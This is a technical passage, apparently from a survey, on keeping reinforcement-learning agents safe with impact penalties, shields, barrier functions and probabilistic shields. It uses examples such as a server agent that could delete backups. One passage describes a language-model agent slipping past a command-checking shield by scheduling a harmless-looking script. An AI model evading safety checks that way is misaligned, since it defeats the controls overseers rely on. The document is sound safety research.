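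The penalties can also miss harm. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a driver on a winding road, who would crash by doing nothing. Compared with a crash, spilling coffee in the car removes no options, so it isn't penalized. Relative reachability also counts unsafe states among the options to preserve. If the server agent permanently removed its own fast action, it would be penalized for losing access to Failed, even though the change made it safer. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) notes that these methods protect the agent's own options, which may differ from those of the people its actions affect.

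### What later work found

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, gave the idea a firmer basis. Their agent earns extra reward for staying able to complete possible future tasks, but only tasks it could still complete if it had followed a default policy from the start. They say the agent has an incentive to interfere if, when it has no current task, some other policy earns more of this extra reward than the default policy. They prove that their method creates no such incentive in deterministic worlds.

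They also found a flaw in comparing actions one step at a time. For example, an agent has to open a door to leave a house, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will break a vase. Once the door is open, the vase breaks by default, so the agent has no reason to close the door. Comparing with the start gives it a reason, but the same comparison led the earlier agent to put the rescued vase back on the belt. In both cases the agent undoes an effect of its own action, and the penalty alone does not distinguish the helpful case from the harmful one.

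Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans's review, *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021), concluded that important problems remained unsolved. Turner's *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) extended AUP to more complex environments based on Conway's Game of Life, but offered no reliable way to stop agents from seeking power. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) used a version of AUP as one of five separate objectives, which the agent ranks in strict order of priority instead of adding together. Overman and Bayati's *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) noted that AUP does not guarantee a limit on how often violations occur. Their method adjusts the weight of a similar penalty during operation to limit the long-run rate of violations, but they say it is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes.

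### Trained models with frozen weights

The theorems about optimal agents don't automatically apply to the systems that companies deploy. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that developers often stop training early and then freeze the model's parameters. Once deployed, such a model does not explicitly maximise any objective, and their paper leaves open the conditions under which it is safe.

After training ends, the reward matters only through the policy it produced. If the server agent never discovered in training that it could delete the backups, and always takes the careful action, it is safe even though its reward makes deletion optimal. If it did discover this and learned to delete them, freezing the weights preserves that behaviour. Error-regret mismatch is the most directly relevant of these results because it concerns the policy that training produces, but it still requires training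 to find the flaw in the learned reward. The result on unlimited optimisation is less directly relevant because a frozen model has limited optimising power, although in the railway example a moderate amount was enough to make a crash likely.

A language-model agent can still learn after its weights are frozen, because it can read documentation, try commands and make plans within a single run. It may therefore find out how to delete the backups in a way that never came up in training. Whether it would then behave as if it were maximising some outcome is an empirical question.

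An agent can cause harm even if its reward accounts for all of it. A language model that samples from all possible continuations gives each of them some positive probability, including a command that deletes the backups. If that probability stays above a fixed floor at every step and nothing blocks the command, the agent will eventually delete the backups, whatever its reward was.

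## Shields that exclude unsafe states altogether

A shield checks each action before it takes effect and can block unsafe ones. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to attach one. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of permitted actions. A post-shield lets the agent propose any action and replaces it if it isn't on the list. In both cases, safety depends on how the designer computes the list.

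### Looking further than the next state

A shield that blocks only the actions that might lead straight to an unsafe state can still let the agent reach a state where no action is safe. Suppose the server has a third state, Hot. The careful action still leaves the server in Working, but the fast action now moves it to Hot with probability $p$ instead of to Failed. In Hot, the careful action returns the server to Working 99% of the time and otherwise destroys it, while the fast action destroys it 10% of the time. A shield that checks only the next state permits the fast action in Working, because Hot is not unsafe. Once the server is in Hot, either action might destroy it, so the shield has no safe action to permit.

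A classical shield avoids this by computing the viability kernel first, with the elimination described earlier, which here starts with Working and Hot. The first round removes Hot, since both of its actions might lead to Failed. Working stays, because the careful action leads only back to Working. The second round removes nothing, so the kernel $K$ contains only Working. In each state $s$ of the kernel, the shield then permits the actions that are certain to stay inside:

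$$A_K(s) = \{a : P(K \mid s,a) = 1\}.$$

In Working, this leaves only the careful action. If the server also had a cooling action that always led from Hot to Working, the elimination would not remove Hot. The shield would then permit the fast action in Working and only cooling in Hot.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) work through a larger example, a 100-litre hot water tank. An agent opens and closes the inlet valve and tries to save energy. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, and up to 1 litre per second flows out. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and after each switch the valve must keep its position for at least three seconds. Because of this last rule, the model's state has to record recent valve positions as well as the water level, which gives 602 states. The shield blocks opening the valve above 93 litres, because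 three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres. When the water is low, the shield keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because 3 litres could flow out during the three seconds the valve must stay closed. The agent has to learn how the heater's energy use depends on the water level, but the designer doesn't need to know this to build the shield.

### Why every shielded agent is safe and no safe agent is interrupted

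If the agent starts in the kernel, it never enters an unsafe state. Every state in the kernel has at least one permitted action, since otherwise the elimination would have removed it, and each permitted action leads only to states in the kernel. The agent therefore never leaves the kernel, which contains no unsafe states. The proof does not depend on the reward or on how the agent chooses among permitted actions. It holds for an untrained agent, an agent that acts at random, and an agent that gets a reward of a million for destroying the server. The risk at each step is exactly zero, so the total risk over a long run is also zero.

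The shield also never interrupts an agent that would have been safe without it. Suppose that an agent running without the shield has a positive probability of choosing an action the shield would block. That action might lead to a state outside the kernel, which is either unsafe or was removed in some round $k$. In a state removed in round $k$, every action might lead to an unsafe state or to one removed in an earlier round. So whatever the agent does next, it has a positive probability of passing through states removed in earlier and earlier rounds and entering an unsafe state within $k$ steps, which means it was not safe without the shield.

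Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, call these two properties strong safety and strong permissiveness, and note that the classical shield has both when the acceptable risk is zero. Any set of safe states that the agent can always choose to stay in is enough for strong safety, but a set smaller than the whole kernel makes the shield block harmless behaviour. A largest such set always exists, because if the agent can stay for ever in either of two sets, it can also stay for ever in their union. This is why, as *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) records, the most permissive shield is unique. It also needs no memory beyond the current state.

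A permissive shield is guaranteed not to interfere only with agents whose risk is exactly zero. In the original server model, the shield still blocks the fast action when $p$ is one in a million. This halves the reward to prevent a failure that would take a million steps on average.

### Removing transitions instead of discouraging them

A penalty leaves the transition to Failed available, so an agent that is still exploring, or slightly short of optimal, may take it. The shield removes that transition, so Failed is no longer reachable from Working, and it needs no threshold that depends on $p$. Basir's theorem does not apply to the shielded system because it assumes that an unsafe state is reachable.

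Alshiekh and colleagues describe the shielded environment as a new MDP in which the blocked actions don't exist, so an ordinary learning algorithm can train in it. Könighofer and colleagues note that algorithms that converge in MDPs still converge with a shield, as long as the shield's rules stay fixed. Since the shield removes no safe policy, the best policy in the new MDP is the best safe policy in the original.

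A shield also keeps the agent safe during training, which no penalty can do if the agent has to fail in order to learn. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained agents in a grid world where they could slip into lava. The unshielded agent learned to earn a reasonable reward but entered the lava throughout training. Agents with shields that tolerated a small risk had few violations and earned high rewards early on.

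But the shield has to stay in place after training. Suppose the server agent proposes the fast action, a post-shield executes the careful one instead, and the agent earns 1. If the training algorithm credits this reward to the fast action, proposing either action earns the same reward, and the agent may settle on the fast one. This is harmless while the shield is in place, but without it the agent would take the fast action. The algorithm can instead punish blocked proposals, but Alshiekh and colleagues point out that the final policy may still include unsafe actions.

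### What the proofs assume

The model must include every transition that can happen, but the exact probabilities don't matter. Könighofer and colleagues replace them with the moves of an opponent, which turns the MDP into a two-player game. In their example, a drone flies between buildings in a wind that may push it diagonally. In one cell next to a building, flying either north or east could end in a collision, so the shield must keep the drone out of that cell even if the wind rarely blows that way.

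An error in the list of transitions is dangerous only if the designer leaves out a transition that can happen. For example, if the list omits a fault that sometimes overheats the server during the careful action, the agent can end up in Hot with no safe action. Including a transition that can't happen may make the shield block harmless actions, but the agent stays safe. The designer can still leave out anything irrelevant to safety, such as the drone's destination, which often makes the model much smaller.

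A shield's permissiveness also depends on the model. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the model and the observations so far, the action would be risky whatever the agent did afterwards. The action may still be harmless in the real environment.

The shield also has to observe the current state, because it can't apply the right list if it can't distinguish Working from Hot. *Towards Responsible AI* considers a mild version of this problem, in which observations arrive a fixed number of steps late. The shield then permits only actions that are safe in every state the agent might have reached in the meantime, and may need to store the agent's latest actions to narrow down those states.

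The agent must start inside the kernel, and every action must pass through the shield. A language-model agent might get around a shield that checks its commands by writing a harmless-looking script for a scheduler to run later. To prevent this, the designer has to include the scheduler in the model or remove the agent's access to it.

A component that blocks actions has these guarantees only if someone has correctly computed which actions to block. *GUARDIAN* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaces each proposed action with the nearest permitted one, but takes the rule for what is permitted as given. If that rule blocked only actions that might lead directly to Failed, it would let the server agent enter Hot. Even a correctly computed shield lets the agent delete the customers' backups if the designer hasn't marked that as unsafe.

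### When no shield exists

If the starting state lies outside the kernel, no shield can guarantee safety, whatever algorithm computes it. *Games on Graphs* (2024) gives the underlying theorem for finite two-player games, which is that from each state, either one player can force the play into a target set or the other can keep it out forever. If the unsafe states are the target and the environment is treated as an opponent, then when no shield exists, the environment has a strategy that forces every agent into an unsafe state. In an MDP, the environment's moves are random rather than chosen by an opponent, so without a shield every policy has a positive probability of reaching an unsafe state.

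A designer who learns only that no shield exists doesn't know what to change. Rodríguez, Shaik and colleagues (2025), in *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields*, therefore search for a short sequence of environment moves that forces a violation. In their simplest example, the environment chooses a whole number $x$ at each step and the system answers with a whole number $y$. There are two rules:

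- If $x$ is below 2, the next $y$ must be above 1.
- If $x$ is 2 or more, the current $y$ must be below $x$.

Each rule is easy to satisfy alone. But if the environment plays 1 and then 2, the second $y$ must be a whole number strictly between 1 and 2, and no such number exists.

To find such a sequence, the method makes $k$ copies of the rules, one per step, and asks a solver whether

$$\exists x_0,\dots,x_{k-1}\;\forall y_0,\dots,y_{k-1}:\ \text{some rule is broken}.$$

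The search tries $k = 1$, then $k = 2$ and so on, so the first explanation it finds is as short as possible. Sometimes no fixed sequence of environment moves works, but the environment can win by reacting to the system's earlier moves. The solver then has to handle alternating quantifiers, $\exists x_0\,\forall y_0\,\exists x_1\,\forall y_1 \ldots$ Rodríguez and colleagues prove that if no shield exists for a safety specification of the kind they consider, this second search succeeds for some $k$.

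Checking reactive strategies is much slower than checking fixed sequences. On the industrial benchmarks, the faster of two solving methods checked fixed sequences of up to 100 steps in 8 to 14 seconds, after a few seconds of preparation. Checking reactive strategies of up to 10 steps took about 6 to 90 minutes, and many of the checks up to 20 steps did not finish.

The explanations can help a designer find a repair. For a drone that had to avoid obstacles, one explanation showed wind so strong that no action could prevent a collision. Another showed wind that reversed direction from one step to the next, which Rodríguez and colleagues considered unrealistic. The designer could rule out such reversals in the model and might then obtain a shield, but its guarantee would hold only if the real wind never behaved that way. The designer could instead start the agent in a safer state, give it another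 action, such as cooling for the overheated server, or weaken the safety requirement. If every action has some tiny risk of failure, the kernel is empty, and weakening the requirement may be the only choice.

### Computing the kernel in large models

Eliminating states round by round can mean checking the same state many times. A faster algorithm works backwards from the unsafe states. For each state known to be outside the kernel, it crosses off every action that might lead there. When a state has no actions left, it is outside the kernel too, and the algorithm processes it the same way. The algorithm handles each transition only once, so its running time is proportional to the number of transitions.

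Shields are difficult to compute for large models. Könighofer and colleagues report that the best shielding methods can handle environments with billions of states, but the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables. Eighty variables with 70 possible values each have more than $10^{147}$ combinations. Schmalz and Jain (2026), in *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems*, tested problems of up to about this size. The backward algorithm ran out of memory while listing the unsafe states. A compressed representation held that list but grew too large after a few backward steps.

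Their own algorithm, iPI, checks only whether one given state lies inside the kernel. It picks an action for each state it visits and follows every possible outcome. If every action in a visited state might lead to a state already known to be outside the kernel, iPI marks the visited state as outside too and changes the policy that led there. It stops when the current policy can no longer reach a marked state, or when it marks the starting state. Each unsuccessful pass marks at least one new state, so there can be no more passes than states. With $n$ states, $m$ state-action pairs and at most $b$ outcomes per action, the running time is at most proportional to $bmn$, compared with $bm$ for the backward algorithm.

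In practice iPI is much faster because it can stop as soon as it finds one safe policy, which may visit only a tiny part of the model. It decided nearly all the test problems within a second. An earlier algorithm, TarjanSafe, can also stop early but can take exponential time. It matched iPI on most benchmarks but fell far behind on a version of Flappy Bird in which the bird has to avoid obstacles forever.

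Schmalz and Jain use these checks to find faults in trained policies. A fault is an action that might take the agent out of the kernel, such as the fast action in Working. In principle, a shield could run the same check during operation and permit an action only if every state it might lead to passes. The shield would not need to compute the whole kernel, but each check would have to finish before the agent could act.

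### Control barrier functions

Robots and vehicles move through continuous spaces, where no algorithm can go through the states one by one. Engineers instead look for a *control barrier function*, a function $h$ that is positive at every unsafe state and at most zero throughout a region where the system can remain. Let $f(x,u)$ be the next state when the system is in state $x$ and receives input $u$. For every $x$ with $h(x) \le 0$, some available input must satisfy

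$$h(f(x,u)) \le (1-\alpha)\,h(x),$$

where $\alpha$ is a constant between 0 and 1. *Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2025) uses an equivalent condition. If $h(x)$ is zero or negative, the right-hand side is too, so the next state also has $h \le 0$. By induction, the system never leaves the region. A shield built on $h$ permits exactly the inputs that satisfy the inequality.

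For example, consider a car driving towards a cliff at speed $v$, a distance $d$ from the edge, with brakes that slow it by at most $a$. Its stopping distance is $v^2/2a$. At 20 metres per second with $a = 5$, that is 40 metres, so a car 30 metres from the edge has not yet crashed but can no longer avoid it. This is the continuous version of Hot. A valid barrier is

$$h = \frac{v^2}{2a} - d,$$

the stopping distance minus the remaining distance. Full braking shortens both by the same amount and leaves $h$ unchanged, so it always satisfies the inequality. The simpler choice $h = -d$ fails, because a car that is at the edge and still moving has $h = 0$, but no input keeps it from going over.

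The constant $\alpha$ limits how fast the car may use up its margin. At 100 metres from the edge and 20 metres per second, $h$ is −60. Coasting for one second raises it to −40. With $\alpha = 1$ the shield permits this, since $h$ only has to stay at or below zero. With $\alpha = 0.1$ it must stay at or below −54, so the car already has to brake. A small $\alpha$ makes driving smoother, but the shield then interrupts drivers who would have stopped in time. It also does this if the region with $h \le 0$ is smaller than the viability kernel, so a barrier function guarantees safety but not permissiveness.

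Finding a valid barrier is hard because the inequality has to hold at infinitely many states, using only inputs the machine can produce. If ice halves the braking power, the stopping distance doubles to 80 metres and the barrier computed for a dry road is no longer valid. *Sample Efficient Certification* notes that existing tools can check the constraints on $h$ at individual states, but cannot check the inequality about the next state without further restrictions.

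*Synthesizing Min-Max Control Barrier Functions For Switched Affine Systems* (2025) searches for barriers for systems that switch between a finite number of linear modes. Each candidate is built from linear pieces, and a solver looks for a state inside the region where no mode satisfies the required condition. If the solver proves that no such state exists, the barrier is valid. Otherwise, the state it finds becomes a constraint on the next candidate. *Formal Verification of Control Lyapunov-Barrier Functions for Safe Stabilization with Bounded Controls* (2025) verifies a function that certifies both safety and stability under limited inputs, but leaves scaling to higher-dimensional systems for future work. *BarrierBench* (2025) tests whether language models can propose a barrier and a matching controller from a description of the system. This may speed up the search for candidates, but each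 one still needs a proof that the required condition holds throughout the region.

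## Shields when some risk must be accepted

A classical shield permits no actions when every action carries some risk, and it can permit very few even when some actions are free of risk. Heck and colleagues tested an agent that crosses a slippery corridor with a pit, and a classical shield allowed only 2% of the agent's choices. A designer who finds this too restrictive has to accept some risk, such as a 5% chance per run of entering an unsafe state, and needs a shield that keeps the agent within that limit.

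### Checking one action at a time

The common repair is the *δ-shield*, which judges each action by how much it raises the risk. Let $V(s)$ be the lowest probability of ever entering an unsafe state that any policy can attain from state $s$, and $Q(s,a)$ the lowest attainable after taking action $a$ there. The shield permits $a$ if $Q(s,a)$ is not much higher than $V(s)$. Some versions limit the ratio of the two, but where $V(s)$ is zero this permits only actions with no risk, like a classical shield. Other versions limit the difference. *Towards Responsible AI* compares the chances of staying safe instead, and permits an action if it preserves at least a fraction $\lambda$ of the best attainable chance:

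$$1-Q(s,a) \ge \lambda\,(1-V(s)).$$

None of these checks limits the total risk, as an example in the thesis shows. Applied to the faulty server from earlier, suppose that running it destroys it with probability 5% and otherwise leaves the agent with the same choice. Repairing it destroys it with probability 1% and otherwise makes it safe forever. The best attainable chance of staying safe is therefore 99%. Running the server once and then repairing it gives $0.95 \times 0.99$, or about 94%, which is 95% of the best. A shield with $\lambda = 0.9$ permits this. Each time the server survives, it is back in the same state, so the shield permits running it again.

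An agent that runs the server with probability $f$ at each step, and otherwise repairs it, stays safe with probability

$$\frac{0.99\,(1-f)}{1-0.95f}.$$

This is about 17% at $f = 0.99$, 2% at $f = 0.999$ and zero at $f = 1$, although every step meets the threshold. A stricter threshold doesn't help if each step's risk is also smaller. With $\lambda = 0.999$ and a 0.05% risk per step, an agent that never attempts the repair is still certain to destroy the server eventually. Each check assumes that the agent will act as safely as possible from the next step on, but nothing makes it do so.

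Another option is an absolute threshold, such as requiring every action to leave at least a 60% chance of staying safe. This is stricter than a relative threshold of 0.6, which would permit actions that leave only a 45% chance when the best attainable is 75%. But there may be states where no action meets the absolute threshold, and the shield then has to fall back on the safest one available. The check is also still local, and running the faulty server passes it every time.

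A shield that limits total risk must track the risk the agent has already taken. Heck and colleagues illustrate this with a small MDP, which we can picture as a journey with three legs. On each of the first two legs, the agent can take a safe road or a shortcut with a 10% risk of a crash. The last leg has a 10% risk whatever the agent does. The total risk is 10% with no shortcut, 19% with one and 27.1% with both. Under a limit of 20%, the shield can allow the second shortcut only if the agent did not take the first.

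### Two rooms and a limit of 50%

A classical shield keeps every agent safe and never interferes with an agent that was already safe. Heck and colleagues prove that for any risk limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is an MDP with only five states in which no shield, even one with memory, can do both.

In their example, the environment sends the agent to one of two rooms, each with probability 0.5. Each room offers a safe action and a risky one that always leads to an unsafe state. The total risk of reaching an unsafe state must not exceed 50%. An agent that would take the risky action in only one room, whether left or right, has a total risk of exactly 50%, which is acceptable. An agent that would take it in both rooms has a risk of 100%.

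To keep the agent that is risky in both rooms within the limit, a shield must interfere in at least one of them. Suppose it interferes in the left room. In any run that reaches that room, this agent behaves exactly like the one that is risky only there, so the shield interferes with that agent too, even though it was already within the limit. If the shield interferes in the right room instead, it does the same to the agent that is risky only on the right. This happens because the total risk depends partly on what the agent would have done in the room it didn't enter, which the shield can't observe.

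The argument would also hold with a lower limit, such as 1%, if each risky action failed only 2% of the time. It stops holding only when the limit is zero, because then each room has to be free of risk on its own, whatever the agent plans to do in the other.

### Agents that declare their risk in advance

Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe a shield that is safe and still allows the agent to earn practically the highest reward that any safe policy can. This is compatible with the impossibility theorem because their shield gets more information. Along with each action, the agent declares a risk level for every state that might come next. The level is the highest probability of ever entering an unsafe state that the agent may still use up from there. If the current level is $q$, the declared levels $q(s')$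 must satisfy

$$\sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a)\,q(s') \le q \quad\text{and}\quad q(s') \ge \beta(s'),$$

where $\beta(s')$ is an upper bound on the lowest attainable risk from $s'$. In the two-room example, the agent starts with a level of 0.5. It can declare 1 for the left room and 0 for the right, or the reverse, but not 1 for both. The shield then only has to hold the agent to the level it declared for the room it enters.

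The safety proof is by induction on the number of steps. Unsafe states always have level 1. If the risk over $n$ steps never exceeds the level of the agent's current state, then the risk over $n+1$ steps is at most the average level of the next state, which is at most $q$. The limit therefore holds for every horizon, including an infinite one.

The method requires $\beta$ to be an upper bound on the lowest attainable risk. The usual algorithm for computing that risk approaches it from below, so if it stops early, the agent could declare a risk level that no policy can keep to. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore use variants that approach it from above. The designer also has to know the probabilities that matter for safety and build or train the agent to declare its risk levels. The method can't shield an existing agent that only proposes actions.

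### Pessimistic, optimistic and saturated shields

Heck and colleagues offer shields for agents that declare nothing. These shields fully preserve one of the two properties and weaken the other. The shields differ in their assumptions about the branches that did not occur.

An *optimistic* shield assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible on those branches. It adds up how much the agent's choices have raised the risk above the lowest attainable level, weighting each increase by the probability of reaching that step. On the three-leg journey, the lowest risk is 10% and the limit is 20%, so the agent can add at most 10 percentage points. The first shortcut adds 9. The second would add another 8.1, so the shield blocks it. But in the two-room example, the risky action in either room adds 50 points, exactly what the limit allows, so the shield permits both and the total risk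 is 100%. An optimistic shield never interferes with a safe agent, but it guarantees only that the choices observed in any one run could have come from a safe policy.

A *pessimistic* shield assumes the worst about the other branches. On the journey, it starts from the highest possible risk, 27.1%, and permits risky choices only once the agent has brought this figure down to 20% or less. Taking the road on the first leg lowers it to 19%, so the agent may then take the shortcut on the second. Taking the shortcut first and the road second would carry the same total risk, but the shield blocks it. In the two-room example, it permits neither risky action. The shield keeps every agent within the limit, but it may interfere whenever the choices so far could have come from an unsafe policy.

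A *saturated* shield lies between them. It keeps every agent within the limit, and no shield could permit all the same policies plus another without breaking the limit. In the two-room example, one saturated shield permits the risky action only on the left and another only on the right. A third lets the agent take it with probability up to 0.3 on the left and 0.7 on the right. Heck and colleagues prove that a saturated shield always exists. The most permissive classical shield is unique, but there are usually many saturated shields, so someone has to decide which safe behaviour to give up.

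### Building a shield from recorded behaviour

Heck and colleagues use the agent's own behaviour to make that decision. Their *offline* construction starts with a shield that permits only the safest actions. It then goes through a log of situations and choices, and adds each choice to the shield if the worst agent the shield would then allow is still within the limit. Every intermediate shield is safe, and the sequence approaches a saturated one. The order of the log matters, because permitting a useless choice early can use up risk that a useful one needs later.

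The *online* construction does the same between episodes, without a prepared log. It blocks a new choice the first time and may permit it from the next episode on. Updating the shield during an episode would break the guarantee. In the two-room example, a shield updated this way would permit the risky action in whichever room the agent entered, so every run could end in the unsafe state.

The researchers tested these shields on the corridor, two drone delivery tasks and a battery-powered device that must serve requests before its battery runs out. The results below are for agents trained only for reward. Each cell gives the probability of entering an unsafe state and, after the slash, the share of the agent's choices the shield allowed. The δ-shield is the version that limits the difference in risk.

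| Task and risk limit | No shield | Classical | δ-shield | Online | Offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor, 10% | 12.5% | 0% / 2% | 0% / 2% | 10.0% / 20% | 10.0% / 20% |
| Battery, 5% | 47.9% | 0% / 77% | 47.9% / 100% | 4.7% / 84% | 5.0% / 85% |
| Smaller drone task, 20% | 24.0% | 0% / 21% | 24.0% / 100% | 16.0% / 54% | 20.0% / 66% |

In these three cases, the δ-shield behaved either like a classical shield or like no shield. The constructed shields used most or all of the permitted risk and allowed more choices than the classical shield. The pessimistic shield hardly improved on the classical shield, and the optimistic shield had no advantage over the δ-shield.

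In the smaller drone task, the constructed shields allowed an agent that acted at random about 72% of its choices, no more than the classical shield did. The log was of little use, probably because a random agent rarely repeats a history. A version of the shield that used only the current state allowed 81% at a limit of 20%, with a risk of 2.7%. In the corridor and with the reward-seeking drones, however, ignoring history made the shield much more restrictive.

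Every task had at least one risk-free policy, so the experiments measure how much freedom an agent gains from accepting some risk. They don't test the shields on tasks where risk is unavoidable. The limit also applies to each episode separately, so risk still accumulates across episodes.

### When the probabilities are uncertain

A shield that enforces a risk limit needs the probability of each transition, not only the list of possible transitions that a classical shield uses. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) replaces each unknown probability with a range estimated from data. It keeps the declared risk levels, here called violation budgets, but requires the average of the next budgets to stay within the current budget even under the worst probabilities in those ranges.

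For example, suppose 1,000 trials of the fast action produced no failure. A two-sided 95% confidence interval puts the failure probability $p$ between 0 and about 0.37%, so a robust shield has to count each fast action as a 0.37% risk. If the careful action is known to be safe and the total limit is 1%, the agent may take the fast action at most twice. The intervals for all unknown transitions must also be correct at the same time, so each has to be wider when there are more of them. With 100 unknown transitions and an overall confidence of 95%, the upper end rises to about 0.83%, and the agent may take the fast action only once.

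More trials narrow the range but never bring its upper end to zero. To rule a transition out, the designer must assume a minimum probability for every transition that can happen. If that minimum is 1%, the 1,000 trials are enough to conclude that the fast action never fails. If it is 0.1%, about 3,700 trials are needed to rule out even a single transition.

The paper proves that every policy the shield permits stays within the limit, provided the true probabilities lie in the ranges. It also proves, under some further conditions, that the reward lost to the shield shrinks as the data improve. However, the chance that the ranges are wrong adds to the risk. With a limit of 1% and 95% confidence, that chance is up to 5%, so the overall risk is only guaranteed to be below about 6%.

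Experiments on media streaming, a grid world and Pacman used between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state and action. The robust shields met the required safety level wherever they could be built. A shield that treated the estimated probabilities as exact often earned high rewards, but it often failed to meet that level when the number of samples was small or moderate. With very little data, the probability ranges were so wide that no robust shield existed for some tasks. The safety measurements are rough because each evaluation used only 15 episodes and three random seeds. The samples also came from a simulator, where trying a dangerous action does no harm.

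Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, update the ranges and the shield while the agent trains. They point out that a cautious shield can remain more cautious than necessary. If an action's risk is between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%, a robust shield blocks it, so the agent never collects the data that might show the risk to be 12%. An optimistic shield uses the low end of the range and allows the action, but this exposes the agent to more risk early in training. Their shield checks only whether the agent could still stay safe for a set number of steps with high enough probability. To keep the computation manageable, it ignores risk the agent has already taken, so like the δ-shield it doesn't bound the total risk.

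### A backup policy for continuous systems

For robots and vehicles, a designer can often find a simple controller that keeps the machine safe in a limited region, such as one that holds a pole upright when it is already nearly vertical. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) bases a shield on such a controller, called the *backup policy*. The designer must supply this policy and an *invariant set*, a safe region that the system never leaves while the backup policy is in control, whatever the disturbances.

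The method learns the unknown part of the dynamics with Gaussian processes, statistical models that attach an uncertainty to each prediction. Before each action, the shield predicts what would happen if the agent took that action and the backup policy then took over for $N$ steps. The predictions form a series of ellipsoids that should contain the true state with probability at least $1-\epsilon_t$. If every ellipsoid lies in the safe region and the last one also lies in the invariant set, the shield allows the action. Otherwise the backup policy acts.

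The system starts in the invariant set, and at every step a way back exists with probability at least $1-\epsilon_t$. The probability of ever entering an unsafe state is therefore at most the sum of the $\epsilon_t$. This bound is useful even for an infinite run if the $\epsilon_t$ shrink fast enough to have a small finite sum. Goodall and Belardinelli suggest $\epsilon_t = \epsilon/((t+1)^2\pi^2)$, which adds up to less than $\epsilon$. But the ellipsoids then have to contain the true state with ever greater probability, which depends on two assumptions of the theorem: the model is well calibrated, and the true uncertainty is close to a normal distribution. Small errors in these assumptions matter most for very rare events.

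In ten simulated control tasks, the shielded agents had some violations early in training, before the models were calibrated, but none at the end of training in any of five runs. The theory guaranteed only 90% to 99% safety. The shielded agents earned the highest or joint highest reward among perfectly safe methods in most tasks, but safety could greatly reduce reward. When a cart had to balance a pole while moving at a target speed, they earned about 31 points, while an agent trained under a limit on expected cost earned 152 and was safe 98% of the time.

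In the most complex task, a one-legged robot had to hop forward without falling. With $\epsilon_t = 0.0001$ over 1,000 steps, the theorem guaranteed at least a 90% probability of staying safe, and the robot never fell. But the shield intervened at every step, so the backup policy was always in control. The robot earned the 1,000 points for staying upright and none for moving forward. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute this to the backup policy and the small size of the region in which it could be verified.

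### Certifying one policy for a limited time

A designer without a backup policy can still try to certify that a particular trained policy is safe for a fixed number of steps. Ma and colleagues do this with *conformal reachability*, which doesn't block any actions. They first learn a model that predicts the next state. They compare its predictions with 1,000 recorded runs of the policy and choose error margins wide enough that a new run should stay within them with probability 90%. This step, called conformal prediction, doesn't assume any particular error distribution. Finally, they predict the path from each of 2,000 new starting states and check whether the path, widened by the margins, touches an unsafe state.

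If a fraction $v$ of $N$ starting states pass, the theorem gives a lower bound on the probability of staying safe for $K$ steps:

$$\left(v-\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2N}}\right)(1-\alpha)(1-\delta).$$

Here $\alpha = 0.1$ is the chance that a run leaves the margins, and $\delta = 0.05$ allows for an unlucky sample of starting states. Even if all 2,000 states pass, the bound is only about 83%. The theorem also assumes that a run has a 90% chance of staying within the margins from every starting state, but conformal prediction normally guarantees this only on average. Subtracting $\alpha$ instead of multiplying by $1-\alpha$ would avoid this assumption and lower the bound only slightly when nearly all states pass.

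For a cart balancing a pole, Ma and colleagues could certify their policy for at least 50 steps, while policies trained with five existing methods had no useful guarantee beyond 20. In the drone tasks, two of those methods also produced policies that could be certified for long periods, but their drones had learned to stay roughly in place.

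## When the true state cannot be seen

The shields described so far all need to know the agent's current state. Suppose instead that the server wears out without any visible sign. In Working, the work action earns 1 and moves the server to Worn 1% of the time. A worn server runs as before, but each further work action destroys it 10% of the time. A service action earns nothing and returns the server to Working from either state. (In the earlier version of Worn, no action was safe in both states. Here servicing is.)

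With a wear sensor, the shield allows both actions in Working and only servicing in Worn. The agent works for 100 steps on average, services the server once and earns about 0.99 per step. Without the sensor, the server might be worn after any work step. An absolutely safe shield therefore has to require servicing after every work step, even though the server is still fine 99% of the time. This cuts the reward to 0.5 per step. An agent that worked twice between services would have a 0.1% chance of destroying the server in each cycle, and a 63% chance of destroying it within 1,000 cycles.

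### Shields for sets of possible states

A *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP) is an MDP in which the agent receives an observation at each step instead of seeing the state. In state $s$, it receives observation $z$ with probability $O(z\mid s)$. An agent that knows all the probabilities can calculate its *belief*, the probability of being in each state given everything observed so far. The *belief support* is the set of states with positive probability. To update a support $B$ after action $a$ and observation $z$, the agent only needs to know what is possible:

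$$B' = \{s' : O(z\mid s')>0 \text{ and } P(s'\mid s,a)>0 \text{ for some } s\in B\}.$$

The server without a sensor starts with the support {Working}. After one work action, the support is {Working, Worn}, because a running server looks the same in both states. A second work action could lead to Failed, but servicing returns the support to {Working}.

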